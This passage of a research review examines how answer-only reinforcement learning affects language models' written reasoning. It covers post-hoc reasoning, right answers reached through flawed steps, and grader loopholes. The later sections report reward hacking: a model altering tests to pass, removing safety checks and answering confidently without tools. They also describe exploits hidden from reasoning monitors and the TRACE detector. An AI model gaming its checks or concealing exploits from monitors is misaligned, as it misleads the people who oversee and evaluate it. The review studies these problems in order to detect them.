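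Yu and colleagues also trained the model on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The model seems to benefit from using its written reasoning on these problems, as it does on the chain-following task that provably needs intermediate steps.

But reasoning can be useful without being sound. Yu and colleagues print one of the trained model's MATH solutions to show how much clearer its reasoning became. The problem asks for the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The model wrongly describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also gives 4.5.

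### One task where the working disappeared and one where it improved

Sufficiency depends on a second model's judgement. Alam and Rastogi (2025) avoided this in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* by choosing two tasks in which every question has exactly one correct solution, so a program can check the solution as well as the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each task with GRPO and no KL penalty, and rewarded only the final number.

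The first task is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which means picking as many numbers as possible, in order, so that each is larger than the one before. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606, and the model should report its length, 3. After only a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave terse answers. When Alam and Rastogi took the most common of 256 answers, the trained model gave the right length more often than the untrained model did, but it remained poor at identifying which numbers made up the subsequence.

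They then gave a tenth of the reward for putting text in the required format, including a section for reasoning, regardless of what the text said. Responses stayed long, but the model was still poor at finding the subsequences. Nearly every response now included Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer.

The reward had no penalty for long responses, so something else must have removed the reasoning. Full solutions may have exceeded the limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which Alam and Rastogi raised to 7,680 for the run with the format bonus. Quick estimates of the length the problem asked for may also have been right about as often as the model's attempts to work it out.

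Alam and Rastogi argue that the trained model relied on such estimates. They fitted a statistical model to predict its answers from features of each list, such as the number of items and how often the next number is larger. These features explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none of the variation in the untrained model's. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the features included rough estimates of the correct length, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved the problem properly. Models they rewarded for the exact subsequence were much better at finding it, yet the features explained even more of the variation in their answers, at 78% and 84%.

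The second task is to schedule as many activities as possible without overlaps. The reward again depended only on a number, the count of activities that fit, but here the schedules themselves improved. The share of questions with at least one exactly correct schedule in 256 attempts rose from 14% to 64%. The most common schedule was correct for 34% of questions, up from 0.4%. Some of this gain may have come from the model learning to list activities in the required order, because the program marked schedules with the right activities in the wrong order as incorrect.

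Even on this task, some of the text seems not to have helped produce the answer. The standard method begins by sorting the activities by finishing time, and the model often began with a list it presented as sorted. That list was completely correct in fewer than 1% of responses. A schedule can still be right despite a few sorting errors, but the model is unlikely to have found the right schedules by relying on a step it nearly always got wrong.

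### Answers that a probe can read in advance

Cutting reasoning short shows whether a model could have answered earlier. Researchers can look for the early answer more directly with a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from a network's internal activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question.

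A probe's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, nearly every probe scored above 0.9. The answer was hardest to predict in advance on logical deduction, where scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most there, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%.

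Models can often reach the same answer without the written reasoning, but the reasoning can still change an early answer. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when Cox and colleagues substituted reasoning for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the probes for that task were almost perfect.

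Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. In some cases, the model then made up facts to support the new answer. One model, asked about a sentence in which Lionel Messi shot a free throw, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the stated facts were true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) reports a similar result in reasoning models deciding whether to use an external tool. Probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token, scoring above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. At the strongest settings, altering the activations reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, and the reasoning often supported the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. The model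 normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with its activations altered, its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100.

In both experiments, the researchers altered the activations throughout the response. Some of the reversals may therefore have come from changing the final choice directly, rather than from changing an early decision that the model then justified in its reasoning.

The largest models in this line of work are DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a probe could predict these models' final answers at each point in their reasoning, compared with another language model that read the text so far. The probe did much better on MMLU, a broad test that relies mainly on recall. On 215 of 522 questions, its confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer was at least 90% throughout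 the reasoning. One of the questions asked what "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader of the text improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap in improvement between the two as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227. Even on MMLU, some of the deliberation was real. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often, per step, in responses where the probe was confident throughout.

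These long, unnecessary traces don't fit the idea of a slacker who avoids effort. Boppana and colleagues attribute them to outcome rewards, which encourage relevant, well-supported text but don't encourage a model to be brief or to indicate early that it has an answer. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1's reward was more complicated. Their explanation is consistent with the theory that when nothing penalises length, unnecessary text can persist as easily as a shortcut.

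### Whether answer-only reward is to blame

Post-hoc reasoning can arise without answer-only reward. Cox and colleagues mainly studied ordinary instruction-following models, not models trained to reason for a reward. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained on synthetic tasks using only next-token prediction. After enough training, the model could come to rely mostly on the original problem rather than on the intermediate step it had just written.

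A better test compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with models that look at an image, write about its quality and then score it. The reward depended on how close the score was to the average human rating, not on what the model wrote before it. Li and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning about one image with its reasoning about another. The table gives the correlation between the model's scores and human ratings of the images it was shown.

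| Model | With its own reasoning | With reasoning about another image |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7 billion parameters, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 32 billion parameters, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32 billion parameters, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Before training, both models followed the wrong text almost completely when giving a score. Afterwards, the smaller one largely ignored it and the larger one followed it only in part. But training also made the models' reasoning more informative. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model used the trained model's reasoning, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

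This doesn't mean that the untrained models needed their reasoning, since replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length hardly changed any model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the models less affected by misleading text, which is not a fault in itself. Judging image quality is also an unusual task, because a model can do it from the image alone and may never have needed written reasoning.

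*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) suggests how training could make reasoning generic. The researchers studied models that act over several turns and found what they call template collapse, where the reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the prompt. To detect it, they take a piece of reasoning and calculate which prompt in the batch makes it most likely. When collapse is complete, this method picks the right prompt out of 64 only 1.6% of the time. In a batch of sudoku puzzles, it would often fail to match the sentence about sudoku that Yu and colleagues quote to the right puzzle.

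Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to prompts on which every response earns nearly the same reward. On these prompts, the reward contributes little to the update, while the KL penalty and the entropy bonus contribute as much as usual. They measured this imbalance directly by sorting prompts by how much the rewards varied. The explanation is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, whose reasoning normally depends on the prompt, so it should help preserve that dependence.

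### What readers lose

If developers want only correct answers, skipping unnecessary reasoning is not a fault. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that a reasoning model did about as well on simple problems without its long reasoning, and slightly better on the easiest, so it trains models to decide when to reason. Boppana and colleagues used their probe to stop DeepSeek-R1 once confidence reached 95%. On MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

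People may read the reasoning to check the answer or to check the model, and these purposes require different things from the text. A proof that 7^100 leaves a remainder of 1 establishes the answer even if the model had computed it before writing the proof. A reader checking the answer needs the proof to be sound and complete, but the model need not have relied on it. That reader can't use the text to check the answer when it shrinks to a vague plan, as it did on many of the tasks where sufficiency fell.

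Checking the model means finding out why it gave an answer, how sure it was, or whether it relied on something it shouldn't have. This requires the text to reflect what produced the answer. A post-hoc proof could be flawless and still reveal nothing about this, and a mistake in post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily the cause of a wrong answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes that a model can settle early on wrong answers as well as right ones, and *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases in which the reasoning was often locally sound but the model stuck with its earlier answer regardless.

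A reader can learn more from the written reasoning when the question is harder for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Because they corrupted the mathematics solutions differently from the others, they also ran matched comparisons, which showed that difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. They conclude that on easy tasks the text is not useful for monitoring the model.

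A model that recovers from a corrupted step may have ignored the step, or it may have read it and noticed the mistake. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two cases by having a model sort the continuations, but the share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions they gave that model. So a low rate of wrong answers isn't enough on its own to show that the answers were independent of the written reasoning.

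How difficult a question is also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that in the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could generally predict larger models' answers earlier in the reasoning than smaller models' answers. As models improve, they will probably be able to answer more questions without working them out in writing, and for those questions the written reasoning will be a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

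## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

Written reasoning can also be wrong, like the false rule about odd numbers, and still reach the right answer. Researchers often call such a response a false positive, because a program that checks only the answer accepts it.

### A count by human readers in 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) counted these responses in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, before the term RLVR existed. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Human annotators then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each version of the model.

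Uesato and colleagues trained one version of the model to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. They gave another version only five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then trained it to imitate the solutions that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle up to five times. They trained a third version both ways.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among correct answers |
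|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Selecting by final answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then selecting by final answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |

In one flawed solution, the model calculated that a man uses six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right total for two days. Annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. For the solutions in the second row, both annotators found a mistake in 7.9%, and at least one did in 31.7%.

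The first two rows suggest that selecting by final answer leaves more flaws than imitating good solutions does, but they don't show that it creates flaws, because Uesato and colleagues did not measure the second version's reasoning before training it. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between the first and third rows, where the rise from 11.4% to 12.1% was not statistically significant.

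Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its training labels came only from final answers, yet its predictions agreed more often with annotators' verdicts on the steps (85%) than with those labels (77%). When they used this reward model instead of the answer key to select training solutions, the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, the reward model also chose which solution to submit. They suggest that recognising a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and that wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. They expected outcome rewards to improve reasoning less in other subjects.

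GRPO, a newer method, lowers the probability of wrong responses, whereas the 2022 method discarded them. Researchers now often use competition problems with long solutions that few people can check, so another language model usually judges the reasoning. Wrong steps lead to right answers more often on hard problems. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a benchmark on which 51.8% of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with invalid reasoning.

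### How a wrong argument can reach the right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a reward that scored only the final answer. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then read its solutions to 170 problems and sorted those with correct answers but faulty reasoning into six types.

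| Flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | 34 | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every n |
| Miracle step | 21 | Writing x = 1003 after confused working, with no derivation |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters |
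| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A model that fails to rule out x = 0 may have done everything else properly, whereas a miracle step replaces the part of the solution that the question was meant to test. In one response with a miracle step, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then tried the correct pair without giving a reason, checked it only for n = 1, and declared it a solution.

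Errors can also cancel out. Another problem described a movement made of a reflection, a shift and a second reflection. After six applications, a point had reached (−7, −1), and the model had to find where the point started. The model mistook each part of the movement for a whole application, so it reversed two applications instead of six. The answer was still right because any two applications return a point to its starting place, so reversing two gives the same result as reversing six.

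How often such responses occur depends partly on how easily a faulty argument can hit the answer. With a and b as the success rates of sound and unsound reasoning, and p as the share of responses that reason soundly,

flawed share of correct answers = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table assumes that sound reasoning succeeds 80% of the time.

| How unsound reasoning finds the answer | b | Flawed share if p = 0.5 | Flawed share if p = 0.05 |
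|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess among 1,000 integers | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Blind guess among four options | 0.25 | 24% | 86% |
| Recall that works half the time | 0.5 | 38% | 92% |

Multiple-choice questions are therefore especially vulnerable. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained on such questions, reports that the model could reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. Mang and colleagues' annotators examined 71 correct answers to AIME problems from two versions of their model and found flawed reasoning in 29. Blind guessing can't explain those 29 correct answers, because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999. The faulty arguments, or something else in the model, must have carried information about the answer.

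To test whether the model knew answers without deriving them, Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. Across four benchmarks, the list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. On AIME, 64 random guesses would include it about 6% of the time. The model's list included the correct answer for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, or unsupported jumps to the correct answer, and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They conclude that the model had probably memorised some answers during pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed.

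One of the lists that Mang and colleagues print suggests an explanation other than memorisation. The question is how many numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809, about two fifths of 2024. The model's candidates included 1012, 675, 506 and 1518, which are about a half, a third, a quarter and three quarters of 2024. A model that tries simple fractions of a number in the question could produce this list without having seen the answer. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for memorisation is only a correlation.

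### What happens to the flaws during training

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check solutions from three other models that had reached correct final answers on the DAPO mathematics questions. It flagged flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained one of the three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reward that scored only the final answer. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

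The average share of correct answers with flawed reasoning can stay constant even while a model's reasoning improves. Suppose a model begins with 100 correct answers, all to easy questions, and 30 of them rest on flawed reasoning. After training, only 20 of those answers do, but the model also correctly answers 50 hard questions, 25 of them with flawed reasoning. The overall share is still 30%. Ding and colleagues' data make this plausible, because flaws were most common on questions that a model seldom answered correctly. They describe flawed solutions as stepping stones that help a model early in training and hold it back later.

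On some questions, training improves neither accuracy nor reasoning much. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) examined questions that a model at first answered correctly less than 10% of the time. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy remained below 10% after training on about 30% of these questions, even though the model had earned at least one reward on each. They call these questions unlearnable. The share was 22% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 17% for Qwen2.5-3B.

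Chen and colleagues took 100 questions from each of the easy, learnable and unlearnable groups, and asked GPT-5-mini to rate the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5. The reasoning was worst on unlearnable questions from the start. Training improved it considerably on learnable questions, but it stayed poor on many unlearnable ones, so the gap widened.

One unlearnable question asks for the volume of a region in which all coordinates are positive or zero. The model described the region as a square with corners at negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256, and multiplied it by one eighth without explanation to get the correct volume, 32.

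The formula for the flawed share predicts part of this pattern. If a model almost never reasons soundly about a question, most of its few correct answers will be lucky. But a shortage of rewarded examples doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to learning. Chen and colleagues arranged for every group of eight responses to contain exactly one correct one, and in another experiment trained the model to imitate correct solutions from a larger model. Neither method made the unlearnable questions learnable.

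They attribute the failure to how the model represents these questions internally. The parameter changes that would reinforce correct responses to an unlearnable question had little in common with those for other questions, so learning from other questions helped little with the unlearnable ones. With prolonged training, the reward on some unlearnable questions rose sharply but performance on validation questions fell, as would happen if the model had memorised individual answers.

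Training can even cause a model to give answers that don't match its reasoning. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on ViRL, a collection of questions about images. In some responses, the model submitted a different answer from the one it had derived, such as 10 after a derivation that ended with X = −11. Jia and colleagues tested the model on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks and used a judge model to check whether the reasoning supported the submitted answer.

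| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Correct answers that contradict the reasoning | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Correct answers consistent with the reasoning | 47.3% | 47.4% |

The figure in the third row rose to about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps and then fell, so stopping early would have kept some of the improvement. This measure is also lenient, because a wrong derivation passes if it leads to the submitted answer, as the false rule about odd numbers would. The 47.4% therefore estimates how often the model was correct and consistent, and the share of answers with sound reasoning could be much lower.

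### How far to trust the judges

Most of these results rely on a language model to grade the reasoning. In one check of such grading, Mang and colleagues compared the verdicts of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of human annotators on the reasoning behind 859 correct answers.

| | Gemini accepted the reasoning | Gemini flagged the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found it sound | 462 | 93 |
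| Annotators found it flawed | 9 | 295 |

Gemini missed only 3% of the flawed solutions, but it wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. When it flagged a solution, it was wrong 24% of the time. On MATH500, where flaws were rarer, 50 of its 94 flags were wrong. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations and report a precision of 98.1%, but that figure measures how often it was right when it accepted a solution.

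These error rates make it possible to estimate the effect on other measurements. If a share f of correct answers is really flawed, a judge like this reports about

0.97f + 0.17(1 − f)

A model with flaws in 5% of its correct answers would appear to have them in 21%. Measured changes are more reliable than measured levels, since a true fall from 40% to 20% would show up as a fall from 49% to 33%, which is smaller but in the right direction. This assumes that the judge's error rates don't change with the model's style, but they may. Mang and colleagues' human annotators, for instance, found o4-mini's solutions hard to assess because they were so terse.

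Ding and colleagues found that many of the models they tested as judges caught most real flaws but also objected to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, GPT-4o did poorly on the more detailed task of classifying errors in solutions to grade-school problems. It agreed with human labels 57.8% of the time. Always answering "no error" would have scored 50%, because half of the test solutions had no errors. GPT-4o's score was low partly because it often missed formatting errors, which matter little for judging the logic.

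Jia and colleagues describe their judge's typical mistakes but give no error rate. The judge received only text, so when the answer options appeared inside an image, it had the letter the model chose but not the option that letter stood for. It also sometimes mistook a provisional answer for the model's conclusion and missed a later correction. If training made the model more likely to revise its answers briefly at the end, some of the measured rise in contradictions would come from the judge's mistakes.

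A judge may do better with a complete reference solution. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma et al., 2026) argues that even an ideal judge can't identify sound reasoning if its only reference is the final answer. The paper writes this as H(C | T) > 0, meaning that everything the judge can see (T) leaves some uncertainty about whether a response is correct (C). This is true of a program that compares only answers, but not generally of a judge that reads the whole question and response, because these determine whether each step follows. A reference solution helps such a judge by making the steps easier to check. Jia and colleagues' text-only judge, by contrast, lacked information it needed.

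*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines a model's internal activations instead of using judges. It inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, at 13 points during training. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 3.3 percentage points, but the way the activations encoded the errors did not change. The same method detected a clear effect of training at the token where the model gives its answer. The result covers only one small model and one kind of error, and a model might learn to make fewer errors without changing how it represents them.

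### Why some studies find better reasoning and others do not

Answer format explains some of the disagreement. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the share of multiple-choice questions with a correct and consistent answer fell slightly, from 49.4% to 48.8%, while the share for open-ended questions rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. On multiple-choice questions, the model often reached one answer in its reasoning and then chose a different letter or the nearest option, which can easily earn a reward when there are only a few options.

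Training questions matter for the same reason. Jia and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K, which has no images and requires numerical answers, and tested it on the same five image benchmarks. The share of correct and consistent answers rose from 47.2% to 50.7%, and contradictions became rarer. At the checkpoints they inspected, at most 0.2% of the GSM8K training responses contradicted themselves and still scored above 0.5, compared with between 2.4% and 5.6% for ViRL. Reinforcement can't spread contradictory responses that are almost never rewarded. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer format.

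Two studies that used the same DAPO training questions reached different results. Wen and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose during training that rewarded only the final answer, whereas Ding and colleagues found almost no change. Ding's team trained a smaller model, specialised in mathematics, and used a larger model to judge the reasoning. Either difference could have affected the results, as could how quickly each model began to solve harder questions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to apply one judge to both models and follow a fixed set of questions.

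In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used Qwen2.5-0.5B and GSM8K, the same model and dataset as *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*. They compared the answer-only reward, a reward for the share of steps whose numbers matched a reference solution, and mixtures of the two. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and the validity of the reasoning on 45.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
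|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Valid reasoning was least common of all the conditions in the table when only the steps were rewarded, although Palandye and colleagues conclude that rewarding steps substantially improves both accuracy and reasoning. The reward checked the numbers in each step but not whether the steps fitted together. It also led to much longer solutions, which gave the model more chances to contradict itself.

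Palandye and colleagues found that valid reasoning fell from 56% to 40% with the answer-only reward, while *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* reports that similar training made reasoning more coherent. The results are less contradictory than they look, because the two studies assessed different samples. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* assessed the reasoning only where the answer was correct. Palandye and colleagues chose their 45 questions so that a third needed at least six steps, compared with about a ninth of the full test set. The fall in validity was also only seven questions, and they trained the model once under each condition, so chance could explain much of it.

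How often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning also depends on the strength of the model. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but always through faulty reasoning. They gave these questions to four leading models of 2025 and had people check the solutions. Reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26, and 12 of o4-mini's 25. On a problem about a triangle of numbers, Gemini and Claude both found a repeating pattern in the cases they had worked out and assumed, without proof, that it would continue to row 2023. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary competition problems, because the questions were chosen for their tendency to produce such mistakes.

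## Checkers that can be satisfied without solving the task

The flawed solutions described so far at least had the correct final answer. Some checkers also accept responses that don't solve the task. Suppose the program grading the question about 7^100 accepts any response that includes the correct remainder. A model could then answer every question of this kind with "0, 1, 2, 3, 4" and always earn the reward. Researchers call the flaw in the checker a loophole, and a response that uses it an exploit or hack.

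### Why a checker with a loophole is misspecified

The list of remainders and the proof both earn 1, so on that comparison the reward is only underspecified. But the reward is misspecified, because a derivation with a slip in its last line earns 0 while the list earns 1, although any designer would prefer the derivation. In the table, the designer gives the list a true reward of −1.

| Response | Training reward | Missing reward | True reward |
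|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the remainder is 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest attempt with a slip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List of every remainder | 1 | −2 | −1 |

In earlier examples, the missing reward stood for something the designer wanted but did not score. Here it must also cancel a point the checker wrongly gave. Proposition 3.1 still applies because it doesn't require the missing reward to be positive. If a policy always gives the list, giving the proof instead would earn the same training reward and have a missing advantage of 1 − (−2) = 3, so the policy falls short of the best true reward. This is why Xu can treat exploits and spurious reasoning as the same problem, and describes a weak grader for programming tasks as both incomplete and misspecified.

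The proof and the list are tied in the proposition because optimal Q-values assume a perfect continuation, but a real model gets some proofs wrong and never gets the list wrong. Suppose honest work passes the checker 40% of the time and the exploit passes 95% of the time. When the exploit makes up 1% of responses, GRPO's average advantage in a large group is +1.11 for the exploit and −0.01 for honest work. When the exploit makes up 80% of responses, the average advantage of honest work falls to −1.20.

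The reward therefore clearly favours the exploit, which it would not do in an exact tie. The exploit would spread even if it took more tokens than solving the problem, as long as nothing penalised length.

Harder training questions are usually beneficial, but when the checker has a loophole they favour the exploit, because honest work fails more often and the exploit still succeeds.

### One model, two graders

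Xu's main example is a pair of OpenAI training runs described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). Two copies of a model from the o3-mini family were trained by reinforcement learning on the same kinds of programming tasks. One copy's grader relied on test results but did not detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, this copy was cheating around 80% of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and, by the end of training, attempted to cheat almost 0% of the time.

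The grader is the only reported difference between the runs, so this is unusually direct evidence that a flaw in the reward can cause cheating. OpenAI compared one copy under each grader, so the experiment can't measure how much such results vary, but a gap of about 80 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Xu writes that the stronger grader penalised tampering with the tests, whereas the OpenAI paper calls it only "stricter". A penalty may not have been necessary, because if a grader gives tampering no reward, b falls to zero and any honest approach that sometimes works earns more on average.

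The runs support Xu's claim that models optimise incomplete rewards, but they don't test the "cliff". The change in reward was large, since tampering went from earning the reward to not earning it, and Xu describes the cheating as developing progressively. OpenAI also didn't measure whether cheating took less effort than writing a working program.

Learning to cheat also changed how the model behaved on other tasks. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues asked both copies questions that required tools they could not access. As training went on, the cheating copy became more likely to answer confidently anyway, while the other became less likely to. The cheating copy also became more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its assigned goal. Both copies scored 0% on the main test for malicious intent, but many of the models that OpenAI rewarded directly for bad advice or insecure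 code did show malicious intent on that test.

### Measuring how early a model could have earned its reward

Exploits can be hard to spot because a model can write plausible reasoning around them. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, tried to detect hidden exploits by measuring effort, on the premise that exploiting a loophole usually takes less reasoning than solving the task. They measure how early in its reasoning the model could already have earned the reward, rather than how long the reasoning is, because a model can take a shortcut and still write a long justification.

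TRACE cuts off the model's reasoning at several points and makes it answer at once, as Yu and colleagues do in their measure of causal importance, but it grades the answers with the training checker, including its loophole. In mathematics, the reward is averaged over five answers at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The table gives two invented examples.

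| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Model that uses a loophole | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The score depends on the reward, so the answer can change without lowering the score. If a checker wrongly accepts every negative number, a model that gives a different negative number at each point still scores high. Wang, Joshi and colleagues classify a response as an exploit if its score exceeds the average for the model before reinforcement learning. They assume that the earlier model did not exploit anything.

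To test the method, they planted four loopholes and trained small language models on them.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears before the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Programming | The prompt contains a correct solution and an instruction not to use it | Any program containing a certain common keyword passes |

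They identified exploits by removing the loophole. When the loophole was in the prompt, they substituted a wrong hint and checked whether the model then failed. When it was in the checker, they regraded the responses with a sound checker.

TRACE was compared with monitors, which were language models that read the reasoning and judged whether it was genuine. The monitors had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming, far more than the models they judged. The results use F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were exploits with the share of exploits that were flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a hint in every prompt, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in mathematics when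 only about a quarter of the training questions contained a hint.

In some cases, the monitors had little evidence to work with. After training with the checker that accepted negative numbers, one model worked through an equation, concluded that n = 22, and submitted −22 without mentioning the sign in its reasoning.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used TRACE to look for a loophole without labelled examples. They divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it identified the disguised problem numbers. This result is not very impressive, because they had already told the model in the prompt that exploits typically came with hints at the beginning of the question. But grouping by score did help, since the model failed to find the loophole when they grouped responses by the monitor's verdicts instead.

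TRACE can also raise false alarms. A model that knows the answer to an easy question from the start gets a high score without exploiting anything. Many of the post-hoc responses that researchers have found with probes would also score high. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adjusting the threshold using questions known to have no loopholes. They trained on harder mathematics problems, where an early correct answer is more suspicious.

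### Whether the exploit is the cheapest behaviour

These experiments only partly support the idea that training finds the easiest behaviour that satisfies the checker. Wang, Joshi and colleagues chose loopholes that were easier than the tasks, so they could not observe what happens when cheating is harder than doing the task. They showed that models readily learn to exploit such loopholes, and that the resulting responses need little of the reasoning they contain.

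However, the models wrote longer responses than the loopholes required. A response of just "−1" satisfies a checker that accepts negative numbers, but the model that submitted −22 wrote out a full derivation first. The length of the reasoning changed in a similar way during training whether or not the model was exploiting a loophole. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the keyword loophole in programming, which stopped writing any reasoning.

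In another experiment, Wang, Joshi and colleagues made the hint in the prompt harder to use. For example, they wrote the answer as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, and other versions needed two or three steps of calculation. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to use the direct hint within a few training steps and took longer when the hint required more calculation, but it eventually earned nearly the full reward in every version.

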